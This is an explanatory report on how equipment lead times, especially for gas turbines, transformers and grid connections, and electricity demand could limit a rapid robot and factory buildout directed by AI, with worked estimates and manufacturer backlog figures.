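# Lead times for power generation and grid equipment as limits on rapid industrial expansion

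## How electricity reaches a factory and what a lead time measures

Much of the equipment that supplies electricity to factories takes years to obtain. An item's lead time is the time from placing a firm order to receiving it. By 2026, lead times for high-capacity transformers in the United States had reached as much as four years, according to analysts cited by pv magazine USA (2026), as power-plant developers and data-center operators competed for the same manufacturing slots. Gas turbines, grid connections and new transmission lines also take years.

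Delays this long may eventually affect more than data centers. Some forecasters expect an "industrial explosion", in which artificial intelligence (AI), once it can do the thinking that industry requires, directs robots and factories to build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, tentatively estimates that the first doubling of the robot stock would take about a year. For simplicity, its growth calculations leave out limits on resources such as electricity. If AI could plan and staff a buildout that doubled every year or so, could enough power be supplied in time?

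### From the generator to the factory

Electricity generally leaves a power plant's generator at between 5 and 34.5 kilovolts (thousands of volts), according to *Strategic Transformer Reserves* (2023), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. That voltage is too low to send power long distances. The power a line carries is its voltage multiplied by its current, while the heat it wastes rises with the square of the current. Raising the voltage from 20 to 500 kilovolts cuts the current needed for the same power to a twenty-fifth, which reduces the waste in a given wire by a factor of 625.

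The generator step-up transformer raises the voltage to between 230 and 765 kilovolts. Inside it, two coils of wire surround a core, usually of grain-oriented electrical steel, which is made to magnetise easily. Alternating current in the first coil creates a changing magnetic field in the core, which induces a voltage in the second coil. The ratio of turns between the coils sets the ratio of the voltages. GAO uses the US Department of Energy's definition of a large power transformer, which is one with a capacity of at least 100 megavolt-amperes, roughly enough to pass 100 megawatts. Large power transformers tend to be designed individually.

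From there a transmission line carries the power to a substation near the customer, where another transformer steps the voltage down, typically to between 15 and 34.5 kilovolts. The substation also contains switchgear, which consists of the circuit breakers and switches that connect, isolate and protect the other equipment. When a short circuit occurs, a breaker cuts the current within a fraction of a second, before it can wreck the transformer. Smaller transformers at the factory then lower the voltage again, to the few hundred volts that most machines use.

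These parts stand in a chain, so the power that reaches the factory cannot exceed what the weakest of them can pass:

delivered power = the smallest of (generator, step-up transformer, line, substation transformer, switchgear)

A 500-megawatt generator behind a 100-megawatt substation gives the factory 100 megawatts. If the breakers have not arrived, it gives the factory nothing.

The wider grid depends less on any single component than this formula suggests. Power can take several routes through it, so the loss of one line or one power plant need not cut anybody off. There is less redundancy at the ends, where a power plant may depend on a single step-up transformer and a factory on a single substation. In December 2022 a physical attack on two substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without power.

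An expensive building can sit unused when one part of its power supply is missing. In late 2025, two data centers in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply them (Gittelsohn and Ma, *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power*, Bloomberg, 2025). Digital Realty had applied to build one in 2019, and Stack Infrastructure had sought approval for the other in 2021, each with a planned load of 48 megawatts. The utility expected to finish the necessary $450 million upgrade in 2028, though Digital Realty was trying to get power sooner. Digital Realty's fully equipped US centers cost an average of about $13.3 million per megawatt, and the bare shell accounts for 20 to 25 percent of that. At those rates, a 48-megawatt shell ties up roughly $130 million to $160 million until power arrives.

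A site can be left without power even when the country generates enough electricity. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), a Works in Progress magazine essay on the US grid, argues that the country has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble connecting them to it. A shortage of electricity and a lack of connection both leave a building without power, but they need different remedies. Another power plant would not help a site whose substation is too small.

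### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and capacity factor

A watt measures the rate at which energy flows, like litres per second through a pipe. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Energy is that rate multiplied by time. A convenient unit for whole industries or countries is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is one gigawatt for 1,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running all year gives 8.76 TWh. A clothes dryer might use four kilowatt-hours per load, so one terawatt-hour would dry 250 million loads.

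Works in Progress gives some industrial loads for comparison. The biggest battery factories in the United States draw about 115 MW, and the first phase of TSMC's chip plant in Arizona will draw 200 MW. Stargate, the data-center campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI and SoftBank lead, should reach 1.2 GW at peak load, about as much as ten of the battery factories. If it ran at its peak all year, it would use about 10.5 TWh.

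Generators seldom run at their maximum all year, and the capacity factor measures how close they come:

capacity factor = energy actually produced ÷ (maximum output × hours in the period)

The capacity factor is a number without units, usually given as a percentage. IEEE's *Capacity factor*, a reference page from the engineers' association, explains that it shows how heavily a machine was actually used, which installed capacity alone cannot show. For wind and solar plants, it depends largely on the weather, the season and the time of day, according to EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

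The difference matters when adding up the capacity of different kinds of power plant. At an illustrative capacity factor of 25 percent, 1 GW of solar panels yields 2.19 TWh a year. A factory that draws 1 GW around the clock would therefore need 4 GW of panels to cover its annual energy use, plus batteries or another source for the night. Only about 1.1 GW of gas capacity, running at a capacity factor of 90 percent, would supply the same annual energy.

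### Waiting time and making time

A lead time is the wait for a slot in the manufacturer's schedule plus the time the manufacturer takes to make the unit. For example, a hypothetical turbine maker has an annual output of 10 units and a backlog of 50 units that customers have ordered but not yet received. Each unit takes one year to make, so 10 of the 50 are already in production and 40 have not been started. A buyer who signs today waits four years for a slot and one more for the turbine to be made.

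lead time = backlog ÷ annual output = 50 ÷ 10 = 5 years

If the maker instead delivers 20 turbines a year against the same backlog, the next buyer's wait halves to two and a half years, even though each turbine still takes a year to make.

Building each unit faster shortens the queue only if the factory completes more units a year. Suppose the workers learn to build a turbine in six months, but the factory has only one test stand and still turns out 10 a year. The next buyer waits five years, as before.

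The division comes from a theorem of queueing theory, which Little and Graves (2008) state in *Little's Law* as L = λW. The average number of items in a system (L) equals the average rate at which they arrive (λ) multiplied by the average time each spends there (W). In one of their examples, a chip factory starts 1,000 silicon wafers a day and has 45,000 in progress, so a wafer takes 45 days on average to finish. The calculation doesn't require tracking individual wafers, and the result holds regardless of how many machines the factory has or the order in which it serves its customers.

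The relationship requires some stability. In a system that never empties, the number of items waiting should be about the same at the end of the period as at the start, their average age should not be drifting, and every item that enters must eventually leave. An equipment boom can upset all of these conditions. If customers order 20 turbines a year from the maker in the example while it delivers 10, the backlog grows by 10 turbines and the lead time by one year, every year. If some customers book with two makers and later cancel one order, the backlog overstates what people will buy, and customers further back in the queue get their turbines early.

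The calculation is more reliable for an individual buyer. In a strict first-come, first-served queue with steady output of 10 units a year and no cancellations, the fifty-first customer waits five years, however many others join later. A change in output would alter that wait. If the maker delivers 10 units in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, it clears the 50 earlier orders halfway through the third year. Dividing backlog by current output therefore describes the queue today well, but it is a poor way to forecast waits when factories are expanding.

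### Why growth depends on output

A long lead time shows that orders have exceeded output. It does not show whether output can catch up, which determines how fast an economy can expand.

A shorter lead time does not mean that output is growing faster, as two more invented makers show. The first delivers 10 turbines a year, has orders for 10 more, and quotes a lead time of one year. It has no spare floor space and no prospect of more skilled workers, so it will deliver 10 next year and 10 the year after. The second delivered 10 last year and is on course to deliver 20, 40 and 80 in the next three years. All of these are already sold, so its lead time is three years. A buyer who needs one turbine quickly should go to the first maker, but an economy that needs its turbine fleet to grow quickly is far better off with the second, because its output doubles every year.

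With a three-year lead time, buyers in that economy have to plan ahead. Output doubles every year, so this year's orders are for the fourth year, when the factory will deliver 160 units, eight times as many as it delivers now. Buyers have to commit to that quantity now, and the maker has to believe them enough to build the factory space. So a lead time can delay the start of an expansion, or leave people who failed to plan waiting for equipment, without limiting how fast the expansion proceeds afterwards.

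If equipment suppliers cannot raise their output, they limit how fast generating capacity can grow. Suppose a country has 100 GW of capacity and its suppliers can add only 10 GW a year. Capacity grows by 10 percent in the first year, to 110 GW, and by a smaller percentage each year after. To double capacity every year, the suppliers would have to deliver 100 GW in the first year, ten times their current output, then 200 GW in the second, and keep doubling their output after that. Anything that slows the suppliers' own expansion, such as a shortage of special castings or of people who can wind transformer coils, therefore also holds back the factories waiting for power.

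Recent demand has grown much more slowly than that and has still exceeded supply. US demand for generator step-up transformers rose by 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, doubling roughly every 3.2 years, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported by pv magazine USA. The shortage shows that the industry was unprepared for such growth, but it is little guide to how fast the industry could grow if buyers, governments and a large new workforce were all working to expand it.

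### Why lead times do not simply add up

A new power plant needs a turbine, a transformer, a grid connection and much else, each with its own lead time. The total wait is usually shorter than the sum of these lead times, because much of the waiting happens at the same time. The critical path determines the finishing date. GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide*, a manual for auditors of government projects, defines it as "the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities". Steps off that path have float, meaning they can be delayed by some amount before the finishing date moves.

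*Fundamental Scheduling Procedures*, a construction textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, gives an example in which fabricating a steel component involves seven activities. Their durations total 44 days, but the job takes 32 because some of them overlap. Contract negotiation, final design, fabrication and shipment must happen in sequence, and together they take the full 32 days. The preliminary design and its evaluation happen during the negotiation, and preparation of the fabrication plant happens during the final design.

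The same reasoning applies to a power plant. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the turbine takes five years, the grid connection four and the transformer three, and that installation and testing take another year once everything is in place. A developer who starts all three on the same day finishes in six years, although the four durations add up to 13. The transformer has two years of float, so a faster transformer would not shorten the project. If the turbine's lead time dropped from five years to two, the plant would be ready in five years, only one year sooner, because the grid connection would then be the longest wait.

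Some steps must follow one another, so their durations add. A utility cannot order the right equipment for a new connection until engineers have worked out how large it must be. The order of other steps is partly a matter of choice, and builders in a hurry change it. According to specialists at the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without their rotors or blades, which crews fitted on site later. Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* reports that this was done "just to keep construction schedules from slipping further". Other work on site can go ahead while the missing parts are being made, though the plant cannot generate electricity until the rotor is installed.

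Running steps in parallel also costs money. A developer who orders a turbine before securing a grid connection may be left with a turbine it cannot connect. Rafed Hossain of the software company Cognite describes a related problem in Power Magazine, where slow utility procedures leave available equipment sitting unusable in inventory. A buyer can limit the risk with a slot reservation, a paid agreement that holds a place in a manufacturer's future production before the buyer signs a firm order. The buyer can then keep looking for a site and a connection without losing its place in the queue.

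## How much electricity new factories and robots would need

A robot uses electricity through its battery. It also accounts for some of the electricity in the factory where it works and, if its software runs elsewhere, in a data center. For a whole robot workforce:

average demand = number of robots × (robot body + off-board computing + factory electricity per robot)

Research and planning by AI would add a further block of demand that doesn't depend on the number of robots.

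US power plants generated about 4,429 TWh in 2025, and small solar systems generated another 93 TWh, according to the EIA. Together they averaged 516 GW. World electricity demand was 31,779 TWh, or about 3,630 GW on average, according to figures from the think-tank Ember in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026).

### Running a robot

The Figure 03, a humanoid robot from the US company Figure, has a 2.3 kWh battery that lasts five hours at peak performance, according to the company's *F.03 Battery Development*. That works out to an average draw of 460 watts, about half that of a small microwave oven.

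Dividing battery capacity by running time in the same way gives a fairly wide range for other robots. The 1X NEO, built for homes, draws about 210 watts, based on the 842 watt-hours and four-hour running time in Humanoid Hub's *1X NEO*, a third-party specification sheet. The Unitree H1 draws roughly 430 to 580 watts, based on Humanoid Hub's *Unitree H1*, and Spot, a four-legged robot, draws about 380 watts, based on Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications*. Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 has the highest draw, at about 1,150 watts. It uses about 2.3 kWh in two hours of dynamic work, according to *The Humanoid Robot Bottleneck Is the Battery* (2026), an article on Technologies.org, but this source is weak.

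A robot's electricity use depends heavily on its task. One that carries castings all day will use more than one that sorts screws. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), note that some multi-purpose robots run for only one or two hours on a charge, and that existing batteries are poorly suited to high-power tasks such as lifting heavy objects.

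The Figure 03 charges at 2 kW, so a full charge takes at least 70 minutes, which lowers the robot's average over the whole cycle of work and charging to about 370 watts. If it swaps batteries and keeps working, the average stays near 460 watts, plus charging losses. A reasonable middle value is 0.5 kW per robot, with a range of 0.2 to 1.2 kW. A million such robots would average half a gigawatt, but they would draw 2 GW if they all charged at once at 2 kW, so operators would have to stagger the charging.

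The battery also powers any computer inside the robot. Computing done elsewhere needs additional power, but the amount is mostly guesswork because it depends on how large a model the robot needs and how many robots can share a chip. A top-end AI chip has a maximum power of roughly 1 kW. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other data center equipment. A robot with a chip to itself would need up to 2.5 kW, several times what its body uses. Five robots sharing the chip would need up to 0.5 kW each, and a robot that did all its computing on board would need nothing extra. The 2.5 kW figure may fall, since the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, the same computing would take half the power after about two years.

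### Making a robot

*A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) defines a material's embodied energy as the total energy required to extract and process it. Multiplying the mass of each material in a robot by its embodied energy per kilogram, then adding the results, gives the total for the robot's materials. The table below does this for a hypothetical 60-kilogram humanoid. The masses and energies are assumed round numbers, meant to give the right order of magnitude.

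| Material | Mass (kg) | Energy (kWh per kg) | Total (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Aluminium | 16 | 55 | 880 |
| Copper | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Magnets | 2 | 80 | 160 |
| Battery | 12 | 55 | 660 |
| Chips and other electronics | 2 | 400 | 800 |
| Plastics and the rest | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| **Total** | **60** | | **2,800** |

Aluminium, the battery and the electronics make up more than four-fifths of the total. The metals would need less energy if they came from scrap. Recycling aluminium typically takes a tenth or less of the energy of making it from ore, so using scrap would bring the robot's total down to about 2,000 kWh. Casting, machining and assembly would add to that, as would the metal lost as shavings.

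A robot's price gives a cruder check. Existing humanoids for industrial use cost at least $100,000, and some producers hope to reach $20,000 to $30,000, according to Spencer and Singh. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, according to Forethought's research note (which prints "bn", evidently a slip for trillion). US industry bought 1,020 TWh of electricity that year, according to EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026), or about 0.39 kWh per dollar of value added. At that rate, a $20,000 robot would take about 8,000 kWh of electricity to make, and a $100,000 robot about 39,000 kWh.

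These estimates are probably too high, because much of a robot's price pays for engineers, software and profit, which involve less electricity per dollar than manufacturing does. The materials calculation is too low, because it leaves out the electricity used to make the parts and assemble them. A range of 3,000 to 40,000 kWh to make one robot seems safe, with the lower half more likely for a mass-produced robot. For comparison, a robot that draws 0.5 kW continuously uses 4,380 kWh a year.

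### Running the factories

Robots that build robots also need machine tools, furnaces, presses, compressors and cleanrooms. The electricity this equipment uses per robot depends on what the robots make, but present-day industrial electricity use is a starting point for estimating it.

US manufacturing employs about 13 million people. Dividing the 1,020 TWh among them gives 78,000 kWh a year each, an average of about 9 kW. So the equipment around a typical American factory worker draws nearly twenty times as much power as a humanoid robot. The 9 kW figure is approximate because EIA's industrial sector also includes farms, mines and construction sites, which raises it, and sales exclude electricity that factories generate for themselves, which lowers it.

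Robots could also work day and night, and Forethought assumes that the longer hours alone would let each one do three times as much as a human. If each hour of work needed as much electricity as it does now, a robot working three shifts would account for about 27 kW. That is probably an overestimate where the machinery already runs at night, as in blast furnaces and chip plants.

A second method gives a similar figure. US manufacturing has about $415,000 of physical capital per worker. If a robot workforce doubled every year and kept that much equipment per robot, each robot would have to produce another $415,000 of equipment a year. At 0.39 kWh per dollar, this takes about 160,000 kWh a year, or an average of 19 kW per robot.

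For a low estimate, suppose that the factories already exist and each robot only has to produce one $20,000 copy of itself a year. That takes 8,000 kWh a year, or about 1 kW on average. An economy probably could not keep doubling this way, because it would soon have more robots than places to put them. The table of total demand further down uses a middle value of 10 kW per robot, with a range of 1 to 30 kW. These values all include the electricity for making new robots, so adding the electricity for their materials would count it twice.

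World figures suggest that the American average could be somewhat low. Industry uses roughly two-fifths of the world's electricity, about 12,000 TWh a year, compared with about a quarter of electricity sales in the United States. If world manufacturing adds about $16 trillion of value, that is around 0.75 kWh per dollar, twice the American figure. Countries that smelt more metal and make more chemicals use more electricity per dollar of output, and a robot economy mostly building heavy equipment might resemble them more than the United States.

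### The AI that directs the work

AI data centers already use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they all ran at full power. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their maximum power, then by 2.5 to account for everything else in the building.

AI data centers probably needed between 50 and 60 GW of power capacity by late 2026. The market research firm TrendForce put the need for all data centers worldwide at 161 GW in 2026, with AI servers making up 33.4 percent, or about 54 GW, according to Yicai's *Global Data-Center Power Capacity to Reach 161 GW in 2026* (2026, in Chinese). Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, finds that data-center power requirements have roughly doubled every year, which would turn 30 GW into 60 GW in a year. The two estimates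 are fairly close, although TrendForce and Epoch AI may define an AI data center differently.

Some larger numbers in the news describe plans, such as the projected capacity of about 50 GW for 93 large "AI factories" in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales 2026). The 99 large sites that Epoch AI covers have 20.4 GW of capacity and typically average 60 to 80 percent use of it. At those rates, the world's AI chips would draw an average of 30 to 50 GW in late 2026. A middle value of 40 GW is about 1 percent of world electricity.

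Estimates of electricity use by data centers of all kinds vary widely. Spencer and Singh estimate that they used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW from 114 GW of installed capacity. The Energy Institute's figure is 788 TWh, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. The gap between the two estimates is nearly as large as AI's entire average demand. Spencer and Singh describe the data on the sector as patchy.

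AI's electricity use could grow considerably before robots become numerous. According to Ostrovsky, US AI data centers could demand 100 GW in 2030 if the trend continues, not far below the 120 GW that all of US industry averaged in 2025. The IEA is more cautious. Its central case has 100 GW of capacity in 2030 for all US data centers, including those not used for AI, partly because of shortages of chips and electrical equipment.

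### Demand from 1 million to 1 billion robots

About 550,000 industrial robots entered service in 2024, more than half of them in China, according to Spencer and Singh. Most are arms bolted to the floor. A million humanoids would therefore be a modest addition to industry, but 100 million would be nearly eight times the US manufacturing workforce.

The table below gives the average demand for each size of workforce and compares it with generation in 2025. It excludes existing AI data centers.

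| | Per robot | 1 million robots | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot bodies | 0.5 kW | 0.5 GW | 50 GW | 500 GW |
| Off-board computing | 0.5 kW | 0.5 GW | 50 GW | 500 GW |
| Factories, including robot production | 10 kW | 10 GW | 1,000 GW | 10,000 GW |
| **Middle estimate** | **11 kW** | **11 GW** | **1,100 GW** | **11,000 GW** |
| Share of US generation | | 2% | 213% | 2,130% |
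| Share of world generation | | 0.3% | 30% | 303% |
| **Low estimate** | **1.2 kW** | **1.2 GW** | **120 GW** | **1,200 GW** |
| Share of US generation | | 0.2% | 23% | 233% |
| Share of world generation | | 0.03% | 3% | 33% |
| **High estimate** | **34 kW** | **34 GW** | **3,400 GW** | **34,000 GW** |
| Share of US generation | | 7% | 659% | 6,590% |
| Share of world generation | | 0.9% | 94% | 937% |

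On the middle estimate, a million robots and their factories would need about 96 TWh of electricity a year, which is noticeable for one country but small for the world. The AI data centers of late 2026 already use more than three times as much, so in the early stages computing would matter more for electricity demand than robots.

At 100 million robots the order reverses. Their factories would use twice as much electricity as the United States generates, and their off-board computing would need about as much power as all the world's AI chips in late 2026. A billion robots would need three times today's world electricity supply on the middle estimate and a third of it on the low estimate.

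Total electricity demand depends most on how much electricity factories use per robot. With the other two inputs at their middle values, raising factory use from 1 to 30 kW per robot raises the total for 100 million robots from 200 GW to 3,100 GW. Raising off-board computing from zero to 2.5 kW, its full range, raises the total only from 1,050 to 1,300 GW. The power used by the robot's body matters least, with totals ranging from 1,070 to 1,170 GW. Better batteries and motors would make robots more useful but would do little to reduce total electricity demand.

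Counting robots is a poor way to forecast electricity demand without knowing where they work. A hundred million robots that clean houses and stock shelves would need perhaps 100 GW for their bodies and computing, plus the power used to build them. The same number working in steel mills, foundries and chip plants could need thirty times as much.

### Electricity, heat and fuel

These figures count only electricity, which supplies about a quarter of the energy industry uses worldwide. Most of the rest comes from burning fuel on site. In a blast furnace, coke (baked coal) supplies the heat and removes the oxygen from the iron ore. Cement kilns burn coal, gas or waste to heat limestone. Chemical plants use oil and gas as both fuel and raw material.

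Aluminium is the main exception among the bulk metals, because smelters separate it from its ore with an electric current. Smelting takes around 14 kWh of electricity per kilogram. The 55 kWh in the materials table is higher because it also covers mining, refining the ore and the heat that power stations lose generating the electricity.

A robot economy that kept burning fuel for heat would need less power equipment than its total energy use suggests, because burning coal in a blast furnace, for example, supplies heat without turbines or transformers. It would still need more coal mines, gas wells and pipelines.

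If industry switched to electric processes, the load on the grid would rise. Melting scrap in an electric arc furnace takes about 0.5 kWh per kilogram of steel. Making new steel with hydrogen, produced by splitting water with electricity, takes around 3.5 kWh per kilogram. Replacing all of industry's fuel with an equal amount of electricity would roughly quadruple its electricity use, from 10 kW per robot to 40 kW. The real increase would be smaller, since electric motors and heat pumps waste less energy than the engines and boilers they replace. Even so, if a buildout relied on solar panels for nearly all its energy, its electricity use would be closer to the high estimate than to the middle one.

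### Efficiency and diverted power

Better management could reduce these numbers slightly. Spencer and Singh find that existing AI tools can cut energy costs by 3 to 10 percent in energy-intensive industries such as steel and aluminium. If electricity use fell by the same proportion, that would save 0.3 to 1 kW per robot, about as much as the robot's own body uses. This would be worth doing, but it would hardly change the totals in the table. Superintelligent engineers might save far more, but even if they halved the electricity that factories need, a hundred million robots would still require 600 GW, more than the United States generates now.

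Energy use tends to grow more slowly than the economy, but the difference would probably be smaller in an economy devoted to building factories. Using the IEA's modelling, Spencer and Singh estimate that if AI raised world GDP by 1.3 to 3.8 percent by 2035, energy demand would rise by only 0.9 to 2.6 percent. The gains in that model go largely to knowledge-intensive services such as finance and software, which use little energy, whereas an economy building factories would grow most in the sectors that use the most energy.

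Diverting power from existing users could make a larger difference. According to Ostrovsky, air conditioning uses 12 percent of US electricity and lighting uses 8 percent. Switching off both entirely would free roughly 100 GW, enough for about nine million robots and their factories on the middle estimate, though few governments would try it.

Existing factories are a more promising source, because they already have a power supply. If robots took over the work in US industry, the 120 GW it uses now would run the factories for 12 million robots. The only new demand would come from the robots' bodies and computing, about 12 GW. World industry uses about 1,400 GW on average, enough to run the factories for 140 million robots. In principle, the first 100 million robots could therefore work in existing factories and add only 100 GW, or 3 percent of world generation, instead of the 1,100 GW in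 the table.

Existing factories could use their electricity for expansion only if they made robots, machine tools and steel beams instead of cars, packaging and fertiliser. A government might accept some of that in a war or a race for strategic advantage, but a complete switch would leave people without ordinary goods. That electricity can also be diverted only once. The factories of a billion robots would need about seven times as much electricity as all of world industry uses today, even if nothing else were running, so nearly all of it would have to come from new power plants.

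## Gas turbines: order backlogs and the parts that limit output

Gas turbines are a common choice for customers who need hundreds of megawatts around the clock, and demand for them has far exceeded supply. In 2025 manufacturers booked 51 GW of heavy-duty turbine orders from the United States, compared with an average of less than 10 GW a year over two decades (Luckow, 2026, *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*). Worldwide orders passed 100 GW, a total exceeded only at the peak of a boom in the early 2000s. A buyer who approaches one of the largest makers in late 2026 may not receive a large turbine until 2030 or 2031.

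### How the machine works

The main moving part of a gas turbine is its rotor, a heavy shaft that carries rows of blades. At the front, compressor blades draw in air and squeeze it to around 20 times atmospheric pressure in a large modern machine. Burners in the middle add fuel and ignite it. The hot gas then expands through the turbine section at the back, where fixed vanes direct it onto rotating blades, turning the rotor. The compressor uses half or more of the power this produces, and the rest turns the generator.

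The AE64.3A, a mid-sized heavy-duty gas turbine from the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia, has 15 compressor stages and 24 burners. It produces 78 MW and turns 36.9 percent of the fuel's energy into mechanical or electrical output, according to Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. Most of the remaining energy leaves in the exhaust, which a combined-cycle plant uses to boil water and drive a steam turbine. Ansaldo's combined-cycle plants based on the AE64.3A start at 120 MW, so the steam turbine adds about half the gas turbine's output.

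Hotter gas yields more power from each kilogram of air, so designers have kept raising the temperature. In the most advanced models, the gas enters the turbine section at around 1,600°C, well above the melting point of the nickel alloys in the blades. The blades survive because cooler air from the compressor flows through channels inside them and out through small holes, covering the surface with a protective film.

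The blades also have to withstand the force of rotation. Large turbines on the American grid usually spin at 3,600 revolutions a minute. At that speed, a 5-kilogram blade 1.2 metres from the shaft's centre pulls outward with a force equal to the weight of about 87 tonnes. It has to bear that load for years while nearly hot enough to soften.

### How the rotor and blades are made

The rotor starts as a set of forgings. A steelworks melts the alloy, removes dissolved gases and casts an ingot that may weigh many tonnes. A giant press squeezes the hot metal into shape in several passes, which closes internal holes and breaks up coarse grains. After a long heat treatment, inspectors check the forging for internal flaws with ultrasound, because a crack growing from one could burst the rotor. Machinists cut the forgings into discs, which assemblers typically bolt together in a stack.

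To make the blades and vanes nearest the burners, a foundry moulds a wax copy of each part around a thin ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels. It then dips the wax repeatedly in ceramic slurry to build up a shell. Workers melt out the wax and fill the hollow mould with molten nickel alloy under vacuum.

To make a single-crystal blade, the furnace slowly lowers the mould out of its hot zone so that the metal solidifies from one end to the other. A narrow spiral passage at the starting end lets only one crystal grow through into the blade. Ordinary metal tends to stretch and crack under load at high temperature along the boundaries between its many small crystals, and a single crystal has no such boundaries. After the metal solidifies, a chemical bath dissolves the ceramic core to open the cooling channels.

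Casting a turbine blade can fail at any step. If the core shifts or snaps, or a stray crystal forms, the foundry has to scrap the blade. Blades for heavy-duty turbines are harder to cast than those for jet engines because they are much larger and cool less evenly.

Technicians X-ray the remaining blades, machine their roots and drill the cooling holes. They apply a corrosion-resistant metal coating, then an insulating ceramic one. Assemblers fit the blades to the discs, spin the rotor to balance it, lower it into the bottom half of the casing and bolt on the top. Some makers run complete turbines on a factory test stand, while others do the first full run at the power station.

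### Why blades and forgings set the pace

A factory can finish only as many gas turbines as its scarcest part allows. John Shingledecker and Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) write in Power Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030* that rotor forgings and hot-section blades have become the main bottlenecks. Few suppliers make either part, and both require highly technical manufacturing. Casings are easier to obtain, which helps explain why manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades.

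Turbines already in service need spares of the same parts that go into new ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a foundry casts 10,000 blades a year and 70 percent pass inspection, leaving 7,000. If existing power stations need 4,000 as spares, 3,000 remain for new machines, enough for ten turbines at 300 blades each. Raising the pass rate to 80 percent would leave 4,000 for new machines, enough for 13 turbines, without new furnaces. Because the need for spares stays the same, better casting could increase turbine output by 30 percent in this example while increasing the supply of good blades by only 14 percent.

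Demand for spare parts will grow with the fleet. GE Vernova, the American company that makes the most turbines by capacity, has 130 of its HA turbines, its largest class, in operation and 195 more under contract. Each one that runs continuously needs a major overhaul about every four years, according to its chief executive, Scott Strazik. That implies roughly 33 overhauls a year now and 81 once all 325 are running. Repairing old blades reduces the need for new ones, and EPRI's researchers note that late deliveries have already pushed owners toward repair and re-use.

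Adding suppliers is slow. Approval time varies with the part and the companies involved, and single-crystal blades are among the hardest parts to approve new suppliers for. Only a few companies can make the largest forgings, and many of them already work for several turbine makers. If a turbine maker adds a supplier that is already busy with a rival's orders, the industry's total output rises little.

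A new foundry must show that its blades have the right shape and are sound inside. It typically casts trial batches, cuts some blades up to examine their crystal structure, and holds samples under load at high temperature to measure how they stretch over time. Testing at higher temperatures gives faster results but can cause damage that wouldn't occur in service. Careful testing is reasonable because one broken blade can wreck the rows behind it. EPRI's researchers say that quality problems in strained supply chains often appear only after parts enter service, when their origin is hard to trace. Simulation might replace some of the testing, but a foundry would still need trained people and furnaces.

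Raw materials matter less. Shingledecker and Noble say that supplies are generally sufficient, although competition for nickel alloys and cobalt has raised prices.

The bottleneck seems to be easing for at least one manufacturer. In August 2026 Christian Bruch, chief executive of Germany's Siemens Energy, said the company had made substantial progress on castings and forgings, which had been a major concern six to nine months earlier. He still expected "teething pains" for several more quarters. The company's rising shipments make his claim of progress plausible, though chief executives have reason to reassure investors.

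### How long the backlogs are

GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract at the end of June 2026, with 53 GW in firm orders and 63 GW in slot reservations. The total had more than doubled in a year. GE Vernova reported that it rose from 55 to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025 and reached 83 GW by the end of December. In the second quarter of 2026, the company shipped 3 GW and signed contracts for 20 GW (Jaffe 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). By July it was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

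Siemens Energy had 69 GW of firm orders and 26 GW of reservations at the end of June. During the quarter it booked 15 GW, including reservations that customers converted to firm orders, and shipped 6 GW. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan had contracts for 80 large turbines totalling 35 GW, up from 53 turbines and 23 GW in the spring of 2025. It expected to deliver its newest orders between 2028 and 2030, and turbines for projects still under discussion would follow in 2030 or 2031.

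GE Vernova's total orders rose 96 percent from a year earlier to $29.3 billion in the third quarter, according to *GE Vernova* (2026), a German stock-market report. That added $20 billion to a backlog of $176 billion in June. Turbine orders may have cooled, judging by the title of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*. Siemens Energy ended September with a company-wide backlog of €164 billion, and its executives thought high turbine demand could last until 2035, according to *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026). These sums also cover grid equipment and decades of maintenance, so they can't be converted into gigawatts of turbines.

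The table divides the June backlogs by annual output.

| | GE Vernova | Siemens Energy | Mitsubishi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm backlog | 53 GW | 69 GW | 35 GW |
| Reservations | 63 GW | 26 GW | not included |
| Annual output | 20 GW | 15.5 GW | about 7 GW |
| Firm backlog ÷ output | 2.7 years | 4.5 years | 5 years |
| Firm backlog and reservations ÷ output | 5.8 years | 6.1 years | n/a |
| Delivery for new buyers | 2031 | in three years or more | 2030 or 2031 |

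GE Vernova's output is the annual rate Strazik said it had reached by July, and Siemens Energy's is the middle of Bruch's estimate for the full year. Mitsubishi's is inferred from its backlog, which grew from 74 to 80 turbines in a quarter when it booked ten. It presumably delivered four, or about 7 GW a year at its average turbine size. One quarter is weak evidence for an annual rate. For example, multiplying GE Vernova's second-quarter output of 3 GW by four would give only 12 GW a year and a wait of almost ten years, far longer than the company quotes.

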